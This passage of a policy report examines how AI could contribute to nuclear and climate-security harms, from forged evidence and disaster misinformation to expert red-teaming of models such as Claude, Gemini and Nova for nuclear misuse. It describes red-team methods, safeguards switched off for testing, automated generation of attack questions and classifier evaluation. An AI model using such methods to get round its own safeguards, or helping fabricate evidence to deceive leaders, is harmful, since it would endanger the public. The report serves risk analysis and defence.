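NTI describes three aims an adversary might have in deceiving an American president: to provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation, to make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or to create doubt about whether American forces are ready and loyal. The first would make little sense for the country that the missiles would hit. A state planning its own attack has more to gain from the other two.

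Provoking retaliation makes more sense for a third party. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, warns that a state or group could exploit weaknesses in automated systems to try to start a nuclear war between its enemies. In the following invented scenario, nuclear-armed states A and B are already fighting a conventional war, and a third party wants A's leaders to believe that B has begun a nuclear attack.

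| Step | What AI adds | What stands in the way | What could be observed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricate the evidence | Cheap, realistic voices, images and documents | Details that only insiders know | Earlier fakes of the same people |
| Get it to A's leaders | Consistent messages tailored to many recipients | Secure channels, and staff who check where a report came from | The same claim arriving by several unofficial routes |
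| Survive comparison with other evidence | Little, unless the attacker can also corrupt sensor data | Satellites, radars and human sources | A reported attack that no sensor confirms |
| Stay ahead of the correction | Speed and volume | A direct line to B, and a willingness to wait | Pressure to decide before the checks are complete |
| Prompt an order | Polished briefings that seem to reflect human judgement | Sceptical advisers and the leader's own caution | Planning for retaliation while the facts are still in doubt |

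The third step is probably the hardest. According to Long, American warning of a missile attack relies on both infrared and radar data, and a fake video would appear in neither. A forgery would be more likely to succeed if it concerned something sensors cannot easily check, such as an order to prepare a launch or the contents of a ship.

Leaders usually become more confident when a second source supports the first, and a forger can exploit this. Suppose that A's leaders initially see a 1 per cent chance that an attack is under way. They then receive a report of a kind that would appear 90 per cent of the time if the attack were real and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. Each such report multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.90/0.05, or 18:

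One report: 1/99 × 18 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 15 per cent

Two independent reports: 1/99 × 18 × 18 ≈ 3.3, or a probability of about 77 per cent

If both reports come from the same forgery, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 15 per cent. The attacker may only need to make one fake look like two sources, without improving the fake itself. Tracing where each report originated is therefore at least as important for A's staff as examining the video for flaws.

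In the spring of 2026, a false report set off part of a similar chain of events without any attacker. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it. The analyst had misidentified the cargo, and American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

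Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, but boarding a ship is far from war between two nuclear powers, let alone extinction. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the analyst may have contributed as much to the error as the model did. Even so, a false claim about nuclear weapons, prepared with AI, went from one analyst to forces that were ready to act on it.

### Danger without an attacker

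According to the published account, the ship incident was a mistake, not misuse. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without anyone intending harm. They say existing systems could magnify blind spots in human thinking, speed up an escalation spiral, and overwhelm leaders with information when they have little time. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, was one of NTI's interviewees.

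AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Its disagreement with Slovic and Lin is partly about wording, because in the danger they describe, a person still gives the order, after AI has influenced what that person believes and how much time there seems to be.

Analysts who begin every scenario with an attacker will miss this route. They can check for it by removing the attacker from a finished scenario and seeing whether the harm could still happen. In the forged-evidence case it could, because a system that accepts a forged report may also accept an analyst's honest mistake. Tracing every report to its origin would help against both, but searching for hostile activity would not reveal the mistake.

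A long run of harmless mistakes is weak evidence that a deliberate deception would also be harmless. Honest mistakes happen mostly at quiet times and usually in one place, whereas a forger can wait for the worst week of a crisis, plant the same lie in several places and try again if it fails.

### Fail-safe reviews

The usual safeguard against handing nuclear decisions to machines is to keep a human in the loop. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised this for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that such promises are not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, and can affect how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and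 compare options long before anyone considers an order. A president with full authority to decide may still depend on AI-produced assessments, or have too little time to decide without them.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before anyone relies on it. The organisation thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions.

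In the forged-evidence scenario, a review could trace each route by which information reaches the leader, find where AI selects or summarises it, and test what happens when someone inserts a falsehood. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussions similarly recommended testing the people and the AI system together, since a model that performs well alone may still mislead a tired officer who trusts it too much.

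The United States has completed a fail-safe review, which Congress required in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The review is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it dealt with AI or whether it changed anything. A country's own review also gives it little protection if a rival has not done one and the rival's systems mistake a forgery for an attack.

### The case for AI in warning and deterrence

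Some experts think that AI could make nuclear war less likely. Long suggests that it could combine infrared and radar data with records of earlier missile launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness. Long thinks the risk of a false alarm would probably be modest compared with the risk from today's partly automated system. Many of NTI's interviewees also expected better warning. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

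None of them quantifies the improvement, which would be hard to do. No large-scale nuclear attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train a warning system partly on synthetic data, which represents attacks as its makers imagine them. NTI suggests requiring several different models to agree before they give a warning. If each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given day and their errors were independent, two would do so together only once in a million days. But models trained on the same imagined attacks could easily make the same mistakes.

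AI might also strengthen deterrence. Long points out that it could find new routes for orders after an attack has damaged communications. A government confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. Better surveillance may reassure the country that has it. But the Federation's report warns that AI could help an attacker find weapons that had been safely hidden, and a government that feared losing them might feel pressed to use them first.

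The effect therefore depends on what the AI is used for. In February 2026, more than 60 people convened by the Federation of American Scientists identified eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance to directing the weapons. They did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear world safer. They generally saw little danger in uses such as research and much more in advice to leaders. The resulting report recommends barriers to stop a tool introduced for one purpose from being used for a riskier one without a new review.

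The panellists' most consistent worry was speed. One argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. Whether AI helps depends on what governments do with the time it saves. If AI cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, a leader would have four more minutes to think, provided that nobody expected the decision four minutes sooner.

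## Scenarios in which AI is turned against climate security

Climate security scenarios start from four kinds of harm. False information during a disaster could obstruct rescue, or turn people against a neighbouring country or a minority. A state could use solar geoengineering against others, openly or in secret, or falsely accuse a rival of doing so. Attackers could disable power, water or flood defences just as extreme weather arrives. Companies or governments could falsify climate and emissions data. AI's role in the first kind of harm is documented, since people already use it to fake disaster footage. Hostile geoengineering remains hypothetical, and the scholars who worry about it focus mostly on rivalry between states.

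### False information during disasters

On 26 August 2026 a mass of ice and rock collapsed in the Himalayas near Nepal's border with China, sending a surge of water and mud through valleys in both countries. By mid-September more than 1,400 people were dead and more than 5,650 missing, according to *How China and Nepal are battling flood rumours online* (2026), an AFP report carried by BSS.

Dramatic clips spread on social media within hours of the Nepal-Tibet flood. The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026) describes real footage of other disasters, altered footage, and several clips that seemed to be entirely AI-generated. VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026) examines a clip posted by a Filipino Facebook user, in which a missile destroys a dam and supposedly causes the flood. Another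 clip, made with Google's AI tools, drew tens of thousands of interactions.

Many of the people posting fakes probably wanted money. The Kathmandu Post calls the flood "lucrative content" for those chasing views, and Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* also describes people exploiting the disaster for clicks. This is not strictly misuse, because the harm is a by-product. But a hostile state could post the same clips, and they would mislead a family searching for a missing relative just as badly.

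After wildfires killed more than 100 people on the Hawaiian island of Maui in 2023, accounts linked to China spread a rumour that a "weather weapon" had started them (Bittle, 2026, *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*). The New York Times reported at the time that some of the campaign's pictures appeared to be AI-generated. Another rumour, that the federal emergency agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, did not depend on pictures, but it could have done more direct harm by frightening survivors away from help.

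False information can also endanger rescuers and minorities. Ellison and Newell (2026), in *Keeping Safe from Fires and Liars*, say that xenophobic messages and partisan attacks after Hurricane Helene in 2024 fuelled threats to American relief workers. The Center for Climate and Security's *Climate Security and Misinformation* (2024) lists the scapegoating of minorities for climate disasters as a problem that had already appeared. Neither account depends on AI, but Bittle names it as one of several causes, along with weaker moderation by social media companies and short-staffed government agencies.

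Fake weather warnings are a newer worry. Lead Stories' *Storm Of Made-Up Severe Weather Posts Floods Timelines* (2026) describes viral videos that announce alarming weather for a particular American state. Imitating a forecast in this way is much easier than tampering with a forecasting system. Someone who flees a made-up storm may lose only a day, but after two or three false alarms they may ignore a real warning.

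### How much AI contributes

View counts do not measure how much of this material is made with AI or how it affects people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied misleading posts about extreme weather that prominent climate deniers made between April 2023 and April 2025. The posts drew about 221 million views, but that total does not separate AI-made posts from others, and one person can account for many views. Research on the wider subject is also scarce. The review *Online misinformation during extreme weather emergencies* (2025) screened 289 publications and found only 13 studies that addressed it.

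Even the share depends on what researchers count. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 false posts about a flood are AI-made, and that each of these gets five times as many views as an ordinary false post. AI's share of the posts is 20 per cent, but its share of the views is

(200 × 5) / (200 × 5 + 800 × 1) ≈ 56 per cent

Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI. One widely shared video presented as the Himalayan collapse was real footage of a glacier in Alaska, filmed days earlier. If recycled footage misleads people as well as AI-made clips do, AI provides little uplift, however common those clips become. Researchers could test this by showing comparable groups an AI-made clip, a recycled clip or neither, then comparing what they believe and what they say they would do. The evidence would still be indirect, because people's survey answers may not match what they would do if they had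 to decide whether to leave their homes at night.

AI probably matters more where no suitable footage exists. Nobody could have recycled a video of a missile hitting that particular dam, because no missile had hit it.

### Preparing for disaster rumours

Disaster rumours tend to recur, so officials can prepare for many of them. In June 2026 a coalition of campaign groups warned about the wildfire falsehoods it expected that summer. Climate Action Against Disinformation's *A Summer of Extreme Lies* (2026) reports that the familiar stories returned and that social media companies did too little in response to the warning.

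The Center for Climate and Security's *Weathering Extremes*, a toolkit by Jennie King that came out in September 2026, is meant for emergency managers, public information officers and their local partners. Ellison, the center's deputy director, and Newell, of the campaign coalition, explain its three categories of deception:

- Environmental deception attacks climate science or picks out convenient facts. An arsonist may really have started a wildfire, for example, but that does not mean climate change had no part in how far it spread.
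- Political deception attacks the disaster response, often for unrelated reasons. Russia falsely claimed that a wildfire would have been less severe if the United States had not spent resources on Ukraine.
- Hateful and extremist deception blames minorities or invents conspiracies, such as foreigners stealing the disaster aid.

Ellison and Newell think the effect of a claim matters more than the intention of the person who shares it. This makes sense for an emergency manager, who seldom has time to find out who started a rumour.

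The toolkit covers what officials should do before, during and after a disaster. Beforehand, they build trust and prepare ways to reach people. Ellison and Newell recommend email lists, phone trees and group texts, so that a community does not depend entirely on social media. During the disaster, officials rank false claims by how immediate, widespread and severe the danger is. A false message about an evacuation route that has reached 200 people may deserve attention before a conspiracy theory with five million views, because people who follow the false route might drive into floodwater. Afterwards, officials strengthen their partnerships and communications for the next event.

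The Center for Climate and Security (2025) also held a foresight exercise in Florida with the University of Miami's Climate Resilience Institute. One question in the exercise was how state and local officials could respond to an emergency without federal support and with false information coming from around the world. A team could write such a scenario without AI, then add AI to see which planned responses would become too slow.

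### Geoengineering for power or profit

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. Climate scientists have mostly modelled what a well-meaning planner could achieve with it. In "nonideal" scenarios, the people in charge want something other than a cooler climate. They may want money, military advantage, prestige or a way to pressure a rival. The American start-up Make Sunsets, for example, released small amounts of sulphur dioxide to sell "cooling credits".

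Möller and Young (2026) argue in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* for studying how rival states would use the technology. The work is an essay in PLOS Climate by two scholars of international relations and has no new data. The scenarios that modellers treat as optimal require countries to cooperate for at least 100 years, which Möller and Young find hard to believe when arms control agreements are collapsing. A state with enough aircraft and airfields could begin without other countries' cooperation.

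They give two reasons why standard climate models leave this out. A full model takes so much computing power that researchers can run only a handful of scenarios, and the field developed closer to climate policy than to security policy. A more basic limitation is that a climate model can calculate how particles would alter temperature and rainfall but cannot predict whether a frightened government would shoot down the aircraft.

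Some modellers now use emulators, simplified models that run fast enough to test many more patterns, including erratic ones. Emulators are less precise, and Möller and Young warn that a hostile state could use the same results to design a more harmful deployment.

Many geoengineering researchers doubt that the technology could be used as a weapon, because the user could not confine its effects to an enemy and would suffer too. Möller and Young reply that nuclear and biological weapons are also indiscriminate, and that a state can coerce others just by threatening to use or withhold a technology. They cite interviews in which national security professionals readily compared solar geoengineering with such weapons. A treaty from the 1970s restricts hostile changes to the environment, but the United States insisted on weaker wording, and few people now consider it a legal obstacle to solar geoengineering.

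These arguments show that hostile use is possible, but they give much weaker support to the essay's claim that states are "as likely" to use the technology for other strategic purposes as for the climate. No estimate supports that claim, though the practical proposal does not depend on it. Möller and Young want climate modellers and political scientists to use games and role play to invent worst cases together, and then to bring in people from security, trade and finance, or even novelists. States could use the results to agree on precautions, such as a hotline between leaders.

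The essay does not discuss AI. AI could help far more with creating a false story about geoengineering than with carrying out geoengineering. An AI model might help a hostile planner search through thousands of emulated deployments, but the planner would still need aircraft, particles and years of flights. This industrial effort is the hard part, as it is with the warming gases in RAND's extinction study.

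### Termination shock

Particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. A geoengineering programme would hide the warming from those gases without removing its cause. If the programme stopped, the hidden warming would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. A rough formula shows the pattern:

Returned warming after t years = M × (1 − e^(−t/5))

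M is the hidden warming, and 5 is an illustrative response time in years. If the programme had been hiding 1°C, about 0.63°C would return in five years and 0.86°C in ten. The world has recently been warming by about 0.2 to 0.3°C a decade, so farmers and wildlife would face a change three or four times as fast.

A brief act of sabotage could not cause termination shock. The particles already in the air would keep reflecting sunlight for months, giving the operators time to repair the damage or another country time to take over. The whole programme would have to stay grounded, and a major war or the collapse of a government seems a more likely cause of that than a cyberattack. The country running the programme could also threaten to stop, and the threat would grow more powerful as the masked warming increased. A forged announcement of such a threat could cause alarm while the aircraft were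 still flying. These scenarios are conjecture for now, since no programme is masking enough warming for the shock to occur.

### Accusations without geoengineering

A false accusation needs only bad weather and a suspect. Suppose that a country carries out small, harmless tests for ten years, and that each of its five neighbours has a 1 in 20 chance of a severe drought in any year. If the droughts were independent, the chance that at least one neighbour had a drought during the tests would be

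1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Real droughts often affect neighbours together, so the true figure would be lower. Still, somebody would quite likely have a drought to blame on the tests, and a determined accuser could invent the tests as well.

A country accused of causing a drought through geoengineering would struggle to clear itself. Scientists can usually say how far a drought lies outside the normal range, but that does not prove that nobody interfered. A government that refused inspection to protect military secrets would look guilty. Möller and Young report that security professionals worry about both detecting geoengineering and establishing who did it. AI could cheaply fabricate flight records, leaked memos and satellite pictures that appear to support one another.

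The danger lies in how each side responds. The accuser might prepare to attack the supposed aircraft or try to counteract the supposed cooling. The accused, knowing it has done nothing, could reasonably see these actions as aggression and mobilise. Both governments would then have real evidence of hostility, even though the original claim was false.

### From a flood to a cross-border accusation

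A scenario of this kind can draw mostly on the Himalayan flood. An upstream and a downstream country already distrust each other over dams, and a third party wants them to quarrel. In the table below, the second column lists real events and the third is conjecture.

| Step | In August and September 2026 | What an attacker might do | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood arrives and nobody knows why | Early reports suggested an earthquake | Wait for such an event | Nothing |
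| Evidence of a culprit appears | An AI-made clip showed a missile destroying a dam | Forge video of the upstream dam opening, and an order from its operator | Speed and credibility |
| The story spreads | Posts from Canada to South Korea blamed Chinese dams | Run many accounts that pose as local witnesses | Scale, in many languages |
| The dispute becomes official | China's embassy in Nepal called a claim about a collapsed dam "fake news" | Send the forgeries to ministers and journalists before engineers reach the site | Credibility, if officials do not check |
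| Governments act | China rejected "malicious speculation" and penalised people for online posts | Fake threats from each side to the other | Speed, but the decision remains political |

The real events do not form a single chain. *'Accusation Helps Nothing': China Rejects Nepal’s Flood Trigger Claim* (Ameesha S, 2026) attributes the claim about the dam to Nepal without identifying who in Nepal made it. *'Malicious speculation': China denies Tibet projects linked to Nepal floods* (Varma, 2026) reports the foreign ministry's later denial. Neither article connects the accusation with AI-made clips. People may have suspected a dam because dams sometimes fail.

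A forger benefits most from the period between the flood and a trustworthy explanation, which was short in this case. The US Geological Survey soon traced the seismic signal to the collapse and the debris it set moving, rather than to an ordinary earthquake. Viewers of a forged video of a dam opening could have checked it against that finding and satellite pictures of the intact dam.

A careful attacker would mix the forgery with a genuine grievance. People were already asking whether earlier warnings could have saved lives, and the Chinese embassy also denied having failed to warn Nepal. Even if fact-checkers disproved the dam story, the complaint about warnings could keep the quarrel going.

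Governments can make forgers' work easier by deleting real videos along with the fakes, which leaves people with less to compare the fakes against. BSS reports that eyewitness footage largely disappeared from the Chinese internet, including a video that AFP had verified, and that a campaigner from Reporters Without Borders thought the restrictions had created an "atmosphere of mistrust". Nepal also acted against some posts with genuine footage, but it published regular death tolls and left victims' families free to speak.

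### Attacks timed to the weather

An attack on flood defences does most damage on the few days when they are needed. If a floodgate matters on four days a year, an attacker who disables it for one day chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood:

4/365 ≈ 0.011

An attacker who waits for a reliable forecast can raise that chance about ninetyfold, to near certainty. This doesn't require AI, because weather forecasts are public. The same reasoning applies to cutting power during a heatwave, when people depend on fans and air conditioning, or attacking a water supply during a drought.

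In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, and Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. These attacks show that hackers can physically disrupt infrastructure, but they are not evidence that AI makes this easier or that the attackers timed them for dangerous weather.

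A scenario in which attackers use AI and time their attack to coincide with a storm is therefore partly conjecture. AI might help a small group prepare attacks on several sites at once, or imitate a supervisor who tells an operator to open a gate. Manual controls and a rule that operators call back to confirm an instruction before acting would block many such attempts, but a storm weakens these safeguards. It can flood a pumping station and its backup generator together, bring down the telephone lines and block the road the repair crew would use. As with the steps of a threat chain, analysts cannot treat these failures as independent.

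### Falsified climate and emissions data

People who falsify emissions data usually do so to avoid a penalty or to sell a reduction that never took place. Volkswagen did something close to this without modern AI. Its diesel cars had software that detected official tests and cut exhaust emissions during them. The scheme came to light in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The fraud mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, so it is only a partial precedent for climate data, but it illustrates why checks should use measurements that the suspect does not control.

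AI could make invented readings look more natural, with the small irregularities of a real instrument. That would help most where there is only one instrument. If a thousand weather stations count equally towards an average, raising one station's reading by 2°C moves the average by only

2/1000 = 0.002°C

A single river gauge or a factory's own emissions report is far easier to falsify than the global temperature record, where an attacker would have to corrupt many stations and explain why satellite and ocean measurements disagreed with them.

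Bad data would lead to violence only indirectly. Governments might discover that a rival had cheated on its emissions, abandon an agreement and trust one another less, but many other causes would contribute to any conflict that followed. An AI-made forgery could also make honest data look fraudulent. This may be easier than passing off false data as real, because the forger has to create doubt but does not have to match every other record. Ellison and Newell's arson example suggests that using a true fact selectively is easier still, since it can mislead people about climate change without anyone altering the data.

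### Slow harms and short emergencies

AI misuse is marginal to much of climate security. Droughts, crop failures and rising seas do their damage over years, through poverty and bad government, and a fake video or a chatbot hardly changes that. Even falsified emissions data would take years to affect the climate.

Disasters create short periods in which people must act on very little information. Amber Silver, a professor of emergency management whom Bittle interviewed, says that victims urgently need facts and have almost no way of getting reliable ones. Taking twelve hours to correct a false claim matters little in a debate about emissions, but it uses up a sixth of a three-day search for survivors. IFRC's *Rooted in resilience* (2026), a chapter of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's World Disasters Report, adds that harmful information can disrupt both preparation and response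 in places where trust may already be fragile.

The reply is convincing for false evacuation messages, attacks on flood defences and accusations made before anyone knows the cause of a disaster. It shows that AI could do serious harm in those few days, but not that it already has. In Nepal, AI-made clips added to the confusion while families were looking for the missing, but it is unknown whether the clips delayed any rescues. AFP's account from mid-September describes denials, deleted posts and penalties for individuals, and gives no sign that the dispute over the dams was becoming military.

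## Expert red-teaming of AI models for nuclear misuse

In expert red-teaming, specialists work through the steps of a scenario with a real AI model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. This is harder for nuclear misuse than for most other kinds, because the law often forbids the people best able to judge an answer from saying whether it is right.

### How an exercise runs

The company and the testers first agree on a threat. Amazon (2025) tested its Nova models against two scenarios with Nemesys Insights, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI. In the first scenario, a violent group acquires and uses a radioactive source. In the second, a group acquires highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, and transports it abroad. The choice of attacker affects every later judgement, since an explanation that is trivial to a government laboratory might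 save a small group months of work.

Testers need operational knowledge as well as physics. A physicist can judge whether an answer is correct, but someone who has guarded a facility or investigated smuggling may know better whether a plan would work. Nemesys used eight experts with a mix of operational and technological knowledge.

Testers also need a version of the model that suits what they want to measure. A model that refuses to answer a question may still be capable of answering it, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Google let outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro turn its safety filters down or off. In the chemical and biological tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, experts generally used a version without safeguards. Tests like these measure a model's underlying knowledge, while tests of the released version measure how much of that knowledge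 the public can reach.

Starting with broad tests makes sense because nobody knows in advance where a model is strong. The group that tested Gemini on nuclear and radiological misuse asked single questions about every stage of the threat chain, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics. In a biological test for Amazon, the consultancy Deloitte asked the model 30 questions, then returned to those that had produced worrying answers.

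Software can extend the search. Amazon's automated system starts with questions that people have already found to draw problematic answers, uses a second language model to write new ones, and keeps those that succeed as examples for the next round. This method can produce thousands of nuclear questions, but someone still has to grade the answers.

Graders should score accuracy and usefulness separately, because an encyclopaedia entry may be accurate but useless to an attacker, and a detailed plan may contain an error that would make it fail. Anthropic's experts score chemical and biological scenarios on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could provide). The feasibility scale runs from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without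 significant changes).

The scores are expert opinions, which can differ widely. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third thought it was a very weak assistant and gave it 0 for uplift. With so few graders, replacing one person could change the overall verdict.

Finally, the testers report what they found, the company fixes the problems, and the testers try again. Google's specialists rated the severity of the outside groups' findings and passed them to the teams that train the models and write the policies. Retesting matters because a fix may block one wording of a question but miss another, or make the model refuse questions from engineering students. The outside groups tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not test the final version before its general release.

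### Why nuclear testing needs government

Employees of an AI company usually cannot tell whether a plausible answer about weapon design is right. Judging this takes experts who work for governments or their laboratories and have promised to keep what they know secret.

The experts' grades can be secret too. If a model gives ten different answers to a question about weapons and an expert tells the company that the seventh is correct, the company learns the secret. Even a list of the questions that a model must refuse could help an outsider work out which ones matter.

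American law can make an answer secret even if it draws only on public information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act, as CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts. A model trained on similar public material might produce something similar. Testers who expect this have to work on secure government computers, and the model's developer may never see the conversations that most concerned them.

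In October 2024 President Biden told the Department of Energy and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings, and one such test was already under way by then.

### The NNSA and Anthropic

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in a top-secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in that setting. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests.

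After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share its contents, so the company could use it outside a secret facility. Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier to screen conversations, much as a spam filter screens email.

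A shareable list probably has gaps, because the NNSA would have had to leave out any indicator that itself revealed a secret. A question that only a weapon designer would recognise as dangerous might therefore get through.

Secrecy also complicated checking the classifier. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could hand over real examples. Anthropic instead took sample prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

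### Missed and wrongly flagged prompts

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the headline figure was 96 per cent accuracy, which counts both missed harmful prompts and wrongly flagged harmless ones as errors. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2 per cent, and wrongly flagged no harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, and later corrected this.

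The published rates also make it possible to work out what the test consisted of. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate (3.8 per cent, since the exact accuracy was 96.2) must equal the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

Harmful share = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Real users ask about reactors and nuclear history far more often than about making a bomb, so accuracy on real traffic could be quite different. A high accuracy figure can be very misleading when misuse is rare.

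Eighty harmless prompts with no wrong flags are also too few to show that wrong flags never happen. The true rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent, and the eighty-one years without nuclear use leave a similar uncertainty.

The prompts may also have been too easy. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, whereas real conversations are often ambiguous. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones already used to refine the classifier, which would make it look more accurate. The test is reasonable evidence that the classifier had learned the NNSA's indicators, but weaker evidence that it would detect someone trying to hide their purpose.

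### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic experimentally ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news, a mistake it had not made in testing, after events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. Software that summarises several flagged conversations together then supplied the missing context and identified these as harmless.

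The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the testers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were employees doing routine tests, and Anthropic does not report catching a real attempt at nuclear misuse. It also does not report how many conversations were flagged or how many of those were harmless, so its statement that the classifier "still performed well" is hard to assess.

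Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The indicators should carry over to another chatbot, but the company running it would still have to check how the classifier performed on its own users' chats and find staff to review flagged conversations.

### The dispute of 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered all its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The dispute began with military contracts. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate weapons without human involvement, and the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use.

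The order also affected the NNSA, which had been testing Claude for nuclear risks. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that an agency spokesperson said in early March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. It also mentions a six-month period for phasing the technology out. The spokesperson did not say whether the red-teaming would continue, and it is unclear whether it did. The order need not have ended the partnership, because an agency can examine a product for dangers without relying on it for its own work.

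The government remained interested in testing Anthropic's models. In August, the White House invited the company to a meeting about new voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Neither report shows that the NNSA was still involved.

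Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the NNSA, because it already has the list of indicators. It would have much more trouble updating that list or finding out whether a new model can output secret information.

### Outside tests of Gemini and Nova

Private specialists can test AI models on the parts of a nuclear threat that do not depend on secret knowledge, such as how a group might plan a theft or move stolen material. Google and Amazon paid for quite different tests of this kind.

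| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Amazon Nova |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | An outside group | Eight experts working with Nemesys Insights |
| Task | Answer single questions across the threat chain, then longer conversations on the riskiest topics | Help two teams build and refine attack plans in two scenarios |
| Time | Access for several weeks | A six-hour planning cycle |
| What testers judged | Accuracy, whether an attacker could act on the answer, and potential for both good and harmful use | Not stated |
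| Result | Accurate, but not detailed enough to act on | Not stated |

The Gemini result is reassuring about one model in the spring of 2025. The testers sensibly checked the model's summaries of its own reasoning as well as its answers, since a summary might contain something the answer leaves out. But they did not measure uplift, so they could not rule out that even the vague answers would help a beginner. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable and might supply the missing detail.

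Amazon's exercise was closer to what an attacker would do, because the teams had to produce a whole plan. A plan can show how answers that seem harmless individually fit together. But this kind of exercise takes a lot of expert time and produces very little data, since two teams and two scenarios give only four combinations to compare. If one team did better, the reason might be the model or the people on the team.

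Amazon describes the exercise but does not report whether the plans were any good, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company found any nuclear risks. Nemesys followed the exercise with studies of uplift, and the results of a later controlled trial with Amazon were published.

### Nuclear risks in Anthropic's recent system cards

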